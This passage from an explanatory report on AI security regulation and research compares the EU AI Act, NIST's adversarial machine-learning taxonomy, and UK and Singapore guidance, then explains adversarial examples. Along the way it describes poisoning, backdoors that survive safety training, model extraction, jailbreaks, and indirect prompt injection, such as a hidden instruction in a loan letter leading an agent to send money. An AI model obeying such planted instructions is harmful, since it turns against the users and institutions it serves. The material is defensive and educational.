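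Article 15(4) also covers more than natural robustness. It includes backup plans, which protect the whole system without changing the model, and biased feedback loops, which specialists in fairness, rather than robustness, usually study. The translation holds for the central cases, such as mud and stickers, and an engineer could reasonably start from it. But a good score on a model test covers only part of what Article 15 requires, because the Act regulates complete systems, including their sensors, databases and interfaces. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component individually and then combine the results.

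### Undefined terms

The Act does not define an "appropriate level" of robustness or cybersecurity or set a figure for it. Providers must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and they may leave residual risk if it is acceptable. A model for sorting job applications and one for reading X-rays could therefore need quite different levels.

Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a stricter duty for accidents, because providers have more control over their own errors than over attacks. Their reading is plausible, but a few words are weak evidence of two different standards. Nolte and colleagues themselves found that the English text requires "appropriate" cybersecurity for high-risk systems and "adequate" cybersecurity for certain general-purpose models, while the French and German texts use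 a single word for both.

The AI Act also leaves open how to measure robustness. Article 15(2) only tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between ordinary test data and altered or unfamiliar data, so the result depends on how they define accuracy. Suppose a bank tests a credit model on 1,000 past loans, of which borrowers repaid 900. The model classifies 950 correctly, including 80 of the 100 defaults. On 1,000 loans from another region, with the same share of defaults, it classifies 920 correctly but catches only 40 defaults. Accuracy has fallen by three percentage points, while the share of defaults that the model catches has halved. The bank could report either figure. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", or choosing whichever measure looks best, and want standards to guide the choice.

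"Model flaws" is the vaguest item in Article 15(5). In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but the attacks in the same list do not require such a mistake. Nolte and colleagues found no established equivalent of the term in machine learning research. They propose limiting the term to flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI, because it appears in a paragraph about attacks. A broader reading would bring purely accidental failures into Article 15(5) and make it harder to distinguish from Article 15(4).

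They also propose a test in which a weakness is specific to AI if replacing the model with rules written by a person would remove it. SenseNets' database would have leaked with any software behind it, so its missing password was an ordinary weakness. The test does not clearly classify model extraction, such as copying a credit model by submitting thousands of applications, as specific to AI, because an outsider could work out a simple table of written rules in the same way. Article 15(5) nevertheless covers confidentiality attacks.

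### Opaque decisions

The Act addresses opacity through separate duties to the people who use a system and the people it affects. Opacity fits neither paragraph of Article 15, because a model can be accurate, robust and secure and still be impossible to explain.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, along with foreseeable circumstances that could change them. A bank that buys a credit model should therefore learn from the instructions if the model performs worse on, for example, self-employed applicants. The bank's customers have no right to these instructions under Article 13.

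Under Article 86, a person who faces a decision based on the output of a high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring model, can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank might explain that the score decided the outcome and that existing debts weighed most heavily, but it does not have to explain every calculation in the model. Current methods cannot always establish whether such reasons are true.

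Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides one for fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on that right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. Under the GDPR, she was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

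The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her monthly debt payments had been 200 euros lower.

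Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, but the Court did not let companies refuse an explanation on that ground alone. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This limits how far a bank can rely on the confidentiality of its model to withhold explanations from customers.

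The ruling covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 also applies when a loan officer makes the decision based on a model's score.

### From an article to a standard

EU product law leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, and their national members comment on a draft at the enquiry stage. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may use other methods, but they have to show that those methods meet the requirements.

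CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems, is meant to be the standard for Article 15(5). Under it, a provider first describes the system, its surroundings and the assets that need protection. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results.

The draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems in Article 15(5). A bank might prevent data poisoning, for example, by restricting who can edit loan records, and detect it by comparing new records with old ones. It might respond by pausing retraining, and resolve the attack by removing the false records and retraining the model. It could control the damage by limiting how much any one batch of records can change the model.

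Separate testing clauses cover poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and combined attacks by a "red team", a group that plays the attacker. For adversarial tests, the provider has to identify relevant attacks and specify what the attacker is assumed to know, so the results come with a threat model. China's 2025 standard for generative AI requires only a review of documents on this point.

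The European draft is unlikely to set common pass marks like the Chinese ones. According to its contents list, acceptance criteria take up less than a page, which leaves little room for thresholds for all the systems and attacks it covers. Providers will probably have to set and justify many of their own thresholds. Most providers of systems for the uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, also assess their own conformity, without an outside inspector. An authority could later examine a bank's tests, but it might have no official figure to compare the results with.

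The CEN-CENELEC draft defines some of the terms that the Act left open. It describes a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system's security, reliability or intended behaviour. This is close to Nolte and colleagues' reading. However, according to a note to the definition, model flaws exist independently of attacks, so it is unclear whether the draft covers weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, which are the ones testers need to find. The drafters could fix this by writing "can be exploited", as they do in their definition of an operational vulnerability.

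The draft also defines prompt injection, which Article 15(5) does not mention. It distinguishes instructions that an attacker types directly into a system from those hidden in documents or web pages that the system later processes. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers can use an alternative if they justify it in their documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

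The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, and the German standards body DIN (2026) took comments until 15 July. The draft still has no legal effect, and a standards catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as its publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, the unclear definition of a model flaw could remain in the first edition.

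Other standards are further along. In October 2026 the Commission announced the Official Journal reference for EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes as the first harmonised standard of its kind. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

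### Later deadlines

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, education and employment. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

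Many existing systems will remain exempt for longer. A provider that launches a high-risk system before the relevant date has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and keep using it under the old rules. The amendment does not specify whether retraining on new data, which can change a model's decisions, counts as a change of design.

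Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since August 2026. But it depends on the high-risk classification, which does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so it may be of little use to loan applicants before then. They can already use the data protection right from the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could have a significant impact on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk.

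Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and ways round safety measures.

Adversarial testing has a different purpose under Article 55 than under Article 15(5). Under Article 15(5), a bank needs to know whether an attacker can change its credit decisions. Under Article 55, a developer looks for dangers on a much larger scale, such as whether users can get a model to help them make a weapon. A bank would learn very little from good results on weapons tests about whether text hidden in a loan application could change a credit score.

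Nolte and colleagues found no robustness requirement for general-purpose models equivalent to the one in Article 15(4). Developers do not have to show that a model copes with noisy or unfamiliar data, although research suggests that such data affects general-purpose models too. The gap may have arisen from the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models, and the Council and Parliament added one later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Article 55 partly fills the gap by requiring developers to address systemic risks whatever their cause, so it can cover an accidental failure if the consequences are large enough.

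Whoever builds a high-risk system on top of the model is responsible for the system's everyday reliability. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications will have to meet Article 15 itself, usually without having trained the model or seen its training data. In 2026 the European Union tried to ease this problem by requiring the bank and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

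The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code. It can also require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

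The 2026 amendment also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of many systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect company premises, order access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. Exceptions cover some sectors, including certain systems from financial institutions, so a bank's credit model will generally remain under national supervision.

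## How do the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore classify them?

The US standards agency NIST covers algorithmic security risks in two main documents. Its AI Risk Management Framework describes the traits of a trustworthy system, and its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning lists the ways people attack one. The United Kingdom and Singapore have instead published security measures for companies to follow at each stage of a system's life. None of these documents is binding law.

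### Seven traits of a trustworthy system

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations in any industry that design, build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage.

One chapter of the framework, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven traits of trustworthy AI. The three that bear most directly on algorithmic security risks are "valid and reliable", "secure and resilient", and "explainable and interpretable". The other four are safety, accountability combined with transparency, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others because a system that does its job badly cannot be trustworthy, whatever its other merits.

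NIST places robustness under "valid and reliable". It defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", and adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings. It places adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft under "secure and resilient". The division resembles the one in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, but the boundary is less clear because resilience also covers unexpected events and changes that involve no attacker. Mud on a stop sign, for example, tests both robustness and resilience. This overlap matters less in voluntary guidance like NIST's than in a law, where someone may have to decide which duty a company has broken.

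NIST distinguishes transparency, which covers what happened in a system, from explainability, which covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which covers why it reached that decision and what the result means for the user. A bank could tell an applicant that a model scored her application (transparency), describe how the model combines income and debts into a score (explainability), and tell her that her debts were too high for the loan she wanted (interpretability). NIST adds that engineers can debug and monitor an explainable system more easily, and that they struggle to establish whether an opaque one is accurate, secure or fair.

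Among these traits, accuracy can conflict with robustness or interpretability, and interpretability can conflict with privacy. NIST says that analysis can reveal such trade-offs but cannot settle them, because the answer depends on the values at stake, and it leaves thresholds to human judgement. One bank could therefore choose a simple model that its staff can interpret, and another a more accurate model that its staff cannot, while both follow the framework carefully.

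### How NIST sorts attacks

In March 2025, NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Each class of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion.

The taxonomy first divides systems into predictive ones, such as a credit model, which produce a label or a number, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. Under the taxonomy, generative models can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a review is favourable. A bank that uses a language model to score loan applications would therefore need both halves of the taxonomy.

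NIST classifies attacks on predictive systems by three goals, which it calls availability (denying others use of the system), integrity (forcing wrong outputs) and privacy (extracting restricted information). For generative systems it adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's outputs.

| Attack | Type of system | Stage | Main goals | What the attacker needs |
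|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Predictive | Deployment | Integrity | Control of an input, or query access |
| Energy-latency attack | Predictive | Deployment | Availability | Query access |
| Data poisoning | Both | Training | Availability, integrity | Control of some training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Both | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Control of training data and later inputs |
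| Model poisoning | Both | Training | Availability, integrity | Control of the model's parameters |
| Membership inference | Both | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
| Model extraction | Both | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
| Direct prompting attack | Generative | Deployment | All four | Query access |
| Indirect prompt injection | Generative | Deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy | Control of a document or web page the model reads |

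Some attacks can serve several goals, and the taxonomy lists them under each one. Poisoning a spam filter, for example, is an attack on availability if the goal is to make the filter useless, and an attack on integrity if the goal is to get one particular message through. This repetition is more informative than the overlap between "robustness" and "adversarial attack" in TC260's 2024 framework, because each entry describes a different kind of damage.

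Evasion covers almost any input that deceives a deployed predictive model, though energy-latency attacks, which make a model use far more time or power than usual, have their own entry. Vassilev and colleagues count as evasion the more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a face recognition service, in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else, mostly to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. These were adversarial inputs, but few were adversarial examples in the usual sense of ordinary images altered slightly.

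### Poisoning and privacy attacks

The taxonomy divides poisoning by how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to change. Availability poisoning damages performance overall, so the usual accuracy measures tend to reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen cases and is much harder to notice. Subpopulation poisoning falls between the two and affects everyone who shares certain features. For example, an attacker could add false defaults to a bank's records so that its model refuses borrowers from one district, while its national accuracy barely changes. Vassilev and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that defences against subpopulation poisoning have unavoidable limits.

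An attacker may also control the training examples but not their labels. Antivirus companies, for example, accept suspicious files from anyone and then label the files themselves. The taxonomy calls an attack under this restriction "clean-label" poisoning. Planting a backdoor this way usually takes more poisoned examples, but the attacker needs less access.

Poisoning is difficult because the attacker has to influence training. The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than 24 hours of manipulation by Twitter users. Attackers later misled VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, by submitting many similar samples from one ransomware family.

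The taxonomy uses "privacy" for what security specialists usually call confidentiality. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the records it learns from, so an attacker who knows a person's details and outcome can calculate the loss for that record and guess that it was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training records. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, a correct guess reveals that the person has the disease.

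Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by bounding how much an attacker can learn about any single record. It also protects against attempts to reconstruct training data. It does not prevent model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model's parameters. A bank that has dealt with one privacy attack may therefore remain fully exposed to another. The attacker's goal is a good guide to the damage an attack would do, but engineers need to know the specific class of attack to choose a defence.

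### Prompts, suppliers and agents

The taxonomy separates attacks on generative systems by who carries them out. In a direct prompting attack, such as a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's user. Vassilev and colleagues include this kind of misuse because users defeat a model's restrictions with much the same techniques whatever harm they intend, so the taxonomy can classify the techniques without listing the harms.

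In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read, and the user is often the victim. For example, a bank might ask a language model to summarise supporting letters from loan applicants. Hidden instructions in one letter to describe the applicant as an excellent risk would attack integrity. Instructions to do a long, pointless task before answering would attack availability, and instructions to reveal another customer's details would attack privacy. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of these weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compare this flaw to the one that allows SQL injection attacks on databases. Prompt injection is therefore partly a problem of system design, although the taxonomy lists it as an attack.

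Supply-chain attacks reach a system through the data, models and software that its developer takes from others. The taxonomy supports the concern about shared open models in version 2.0 of TC260's framework, citing research which found that backdoors in pre-trained models can survive both fine-tuning and further safety training. Attackers can also tamper with training data. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy lapsed domains on the list and replace their content. The publisher can counter this by issuing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from each file, so that anyone who downloads the data can check whether it has changed. The hash does not protect against false content that was already there when the publisher compiled the list.

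Attacks on agents are not a separate class. A language-model agent repeatedly produces an output, uses it to run a program or browse a page, and adds the result to its input for the next step. Each step can bring in hostile text, and the output causes an action instead of just being read by a person. The hidden text that would distort a summary of a loan letter could lead an agent with access to the bank's payment system to send money.

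### Weak defences and missing failures

Vassilev and colleagues report that the machine learning algorithms in wide use lack the kind of proof that modern cryptography often rests on, which shows that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Some theoretical results also show limits on what popular defences can achieve. Developers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack may defeat it. The most promising defences against evasion also reduce accuracy or need a great deal of computing power.

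Explainability techniques can help both attackers and defenders. One research group used them to work out which small changes to training data would plant a backdoor in a malware detector, and another used them to find backdoors in finished models. A model that is easier to read and inspect is therefore not necessarily harder to attack.

For generative systems, the taxonomy suggests that developers assume the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it, and design the rest of the system accordingly. A bank, for example, might let an agent prepare payments but require an employee to approve them. This advice is sound even if model defences improve, because it does not depend on anticipating every attack.

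The taxonomy leaves out failures that have no attacker, so it has no entry for a language model that invents a court ruling. The Risk Management Framework covers such failures under "valid and reliable", and in July 2024 NIST added a profile on generative AI that lists invented content, which it calls "confabulation", as a separate risk. A company would need the framework to cover these problems and the taxonomy for a detailed list of attacks to test against.

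The two documents also use "robustness" differently. Vassilev and colleagues say they take the concept from the framework, but describe it as the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy. The framework defines it as steady performance in varied circumstances. A vendor could therefore claim that its system is robust in NIST's sense after testing it only in bad weather.

### American revisions in late 2026

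In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. None of these is an adversarial input or a model flaw, though the change could affect how the framework treats bias. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

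The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST (2026) accordingly named the framework's successor SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 and released a draft for public comment on 9 December 2026. The draft keeps the four functions, and version 1.0 remains the finished edition.

The new name could mislead readers, as the translations of 安全 can. "Super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, but US agencies now use it for AI in general. For example, one of NIST's current projects concerns "predictive SI", which would include an ordinary credit model.

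That project is a set of control overlays, each of which adapts NIST's SP 800-53 to one kind of system. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of hundreds of security measures for information systems, such as access restrictions and logging. NIST's project page lists five planned uses for the overlays: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The overlays could turn the taxonomy's classes of attack into specific tasks for a security team. But by late October 2026 NIST had published only a concept paper, from August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026. The project page still refers to the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, which NIST had planned to update every year.

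NIST is also writing a cybersecurity profile for AI, organised around the outcomes in its general Cybersecurity Framework. The National Law Review describes how the draft combines that framework with the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page says the profile covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI. Only the first concerns algorithmic security risks. NIST held three working sessions on the preliminary draft in April and May 2026, and was still reviewing comments in the autumn.

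In its work on incidents, NIST again groups attacks with accidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people that covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This broader scope suits incident responders. When a bank's model suddenly starts refusing good borrowers, for example, the bank's staff have to act before they know whether the cause is an attack or an accident.

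### Britain's code of practice

The British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code's 13 principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The code sorts duties by stage and by role, so it has no list of model risks comparable to TC260's or NIST's. Its main roles are developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who put it to use and correspond roughly to deployers under the EU's AI Act.

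The code's requirements show what it treats as model risk. Developers and operators must analyse threats that include data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, which reconstructs information about training data. They must also design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. The code therefore covers accidents, but it gives much more detail on attacks.

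Some of its measures apply directly to a bank's credit model. A developer that lets customers query a model should limit how fast they can do so, to hinder model extraction. It should also consider whether the model has functions the system does not need. For instance, if a bank only wants to process text, a model that also accepts images gives attackers another way to reach it with no benefit to the bank.

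Under the British code, developers must test models for security before release, and operators must test the complete system before they deploy it. Developers should also treat a major update as a new version and test it again. This is clearer than the EU's 2026 amendment, which does not specify whether retraining counts as a change of design. But the code sets no pass marks, so a company can show that it tested a model without showing that the model resisted any given attack.

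After deployment, operators should check their logs for unexpected behaviour, including that caused by poisoning or by data drift, a gradual form of distribution shift. It makes sense to group these two because both can first appear as a slow change in a model's decisions. Opacity is less prominent in the code. Developers should make it easy for the people responsible for a system to assess its outputs, for example by making them explainable, but the code gives someone refused a loan no right to an explanation.

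In April 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code, and later developed the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI kept the code's 13 principles and its division of work between developers and operators. The standard gives a buyer something precise to cite in a contract, but leaves the choice of tests and thresholds largely to the companies involved. It is separate from prEN 18282, the draft that CEN and CENELEC are preparing for Article 15(5) of the AI Act, so a company that follows ETSI's standard cannot presume on that basis that it complies with the Act.

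### Singapore's guidelines

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its voluntary *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures. The guidelines divide a system's life cycle into five stages. They distinguish traditional cybersecurity risks, such as a compromised supplier, from adversarial machine learning, which includes data poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract a model or its data.

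The agency defined its subject more narrowly than the British government did. It left out AI safety, fairness and transparency, along with the use of AI for scams, disinformation or cyberattacks. The guidelines therefore cover a model whose training data someone has poisoned but largely exclude a credit model that performs badly in a recession, although the monitoring they recommend might reveal that problem.

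Companies assess their risks, decide which to address first, choose measures and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. During development, they should check their suppliers and protect their data, models and prompts. Once a system is running, they should monitor its inputs for signs of attack and its outputs for unusual behaviour, and give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. The companion guide lists measures to choose from, so a small firm that uses a ready-made chatbot can adopt far fewer than a bank that trains its own credit model.

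The guidelines cover explainability mainly as a factor in choosing a model. Developers should weigh a model's complexity, its explainability and the sensitivity of its training data when they consider its security. Singapore otherwise addresses opaque decisions in its wider AI governance guidance, which has recommended since 2019 that AI decisions be explainable, transparent and fair.

In October 2025 the agency opened a consultation on an addendum about agents. The draft advises companies to map an agent's workflow and look for risks at each step, including the points where it reads outside material or uses a tool. For the bank's payment agent, the map would show where a hidden instruction in a loan letter could enter and which later step could carry it out by transferring money.

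## How do adversarial inputs fool a model, and what can stop them?

Adversarial inputs fool a model because many tiny changes, each too small for a person to notice, can add up to a large change in the model's output. The two main defences are adversarial training, which makes these attacks harder, and randomised smoothing, which guarantees that changes below a certain size will not alter the answer. Both usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and need extra computing, and neither covers every change an attacker could make.

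### What counts as a small change

Most of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs that someone has altered slightly. Suppose a model f gives the correct label y for an input x. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the list of changes and ε (epsilon) is the largest size the researcher allows. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer.

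Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an input in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. Each pixel of a colour image has three values between 0 and 255, and the common limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this norm allows large changes to a few values or small changes to many.

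Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values greatly, yet the picture looks the same. The norms suit loan applications even less well, because changing one entry from "unemployed" to "employed" is a tiny edit that should affect the decision.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model has 1,000 features, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and a positive score means "stop sign". A photograph of a stop sign scores 0.6. An attacker lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each feature that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign.

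Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because about half would raise it and half would lower it. The attacker moves it some thirty times as far by choosing the direction of every change. The number of features also matters, because with only ten, even well-chosen changes would move the score by just 0.01. Images are especially vulnerable because they often contain more than 100,000 values.

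*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that adversarial inputs fool neural networks because the networks, though not linear, are designed to behave in nearly linear ways, which makes them easier to train. If this is right, an attack that treats a network as linear should work, and it did. The attack uses the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each input value changed slightly. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters. The attacker leaves those parameters unchanged and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

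One such step made a network that read handwritten digits misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The changes were visible in that test, but people could still read the digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's answer on ordinary photographs with alterations no larger than the smallest brightness step an image file can store.

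### From the discovery to road signs

The phenomenon was a surprise when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried. One network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The direction of the changes mattered far more than their size. For one digit-reading network, changes averaging 0.058 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 caused an error on every image, while random noise of 0.1 caused none.

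Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one network often fools another, even one trained on entirely different images. The transfer rate ranged from 2 to 87 percent, depending on the pair of models. An attacker who cannot inspect a company's model can therefore build a substitute and use it to prepare the attack.

These early attacks altered image files. An attacker on the street has to alter an object that a camera will see from changing distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, searched for a single pattern that would fool the classifier across many photographs of a stop sign. They confined the changes to the sign's surface, shaped some of them like graffiti, and avoided colours a printer could not reproduce. They had white-box access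 to the classifier.

The researchers first photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. Black and white stickers made the classifier label the stop sign "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs, while stickers arranged as graffiti lettering succeeded in two thirds. The researchers then filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The black and white stickers succeeded in 84.8 percent of those frames. The classifier recognised an unaltered stop sign every time. Against another classifier, trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers succeeded in 80 percent of the photographs and 87.5 percent of the frames.

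However, Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the intended wrong label in 70 percent of cases for one classifier and 60 percent for the other. A real car also has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites another group's tests in which the same attack did not fool the leading object detectors of the time, although Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version fooled one detector.

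### Attacks on commercial cars

Tests on cars that people can buy give a better idea of the practical risk. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four vehicle models from leading brands in the United States. They focused on attacks that hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. Since they had no access to the manufacturers' software, they prepared the attacks on public models and relied on them transferring to the cars.

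Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. But some attacks fooled a particular function of a particular car every time. The low average understates the risk to that car's owner, and an attacker could look for the vulnerable car model.

Part of the difference comes from how the cars use what their cameras detect. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign and the attack hides it 90 percent of the time, the car will miss it in only about 12 percent of approaches. Real video frames are not independent, so the true figure would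 differ. But Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of 50 to 90 percent dropped to 6.6 percent or less when success meant hiding the sign throughout the approach, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

The same memory makes fake signs more dangerous, because the car only has to detect them once. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign that fools the camera 10 percent of the time would succeed in 88 percent of approaches. A design choice unrelated to the model's parameters can therefore protect a car against one attack and expose it to another.

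Attackers also don't have to keep their changes small. The fraudsters who showed masks and photographs to ID.me's face recognition system in 2020 could use disguises that a person would notice, because they expected only a machine to check them. A model's low error rate against tiny changes is weak evidence that it would resist that kind of attack.

### Why models learn fragile patterns

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the weights reflect real patterns in the data. Some patterns predict the right label well but are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. Since ordinary training rewards only accuracy, the model uses these faint patterns along with the ones people rely on, such as ears and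 tails.

They define a feature as any number φ(x) calculated from an input x, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. Labels y are either 1 or −1, and features are scaled to average zero. A feature is useful if the average of y · φ(x) is above zero, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A fragile or "non-robust" feature is useful on ordinary inputs but fails this stricter test.

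The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog, for example, so slightly that it still looked like a dog, but an ordinary model classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". They did the same throughout the training set, choosing the new classes at random, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new model trained on this set correctly classified 63.3 percent of normal photographs, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. The faint changes must have contained information about what real cats, and the other classes, look like.

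In a harder version, all images in a class received the same wrong label, so every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. The visible patterns now pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the new model still reached 43.7 percent accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, using a robust model to produce images with most of the fragile patterns removed. A model trained normally on those images was considerably resistant to attack.

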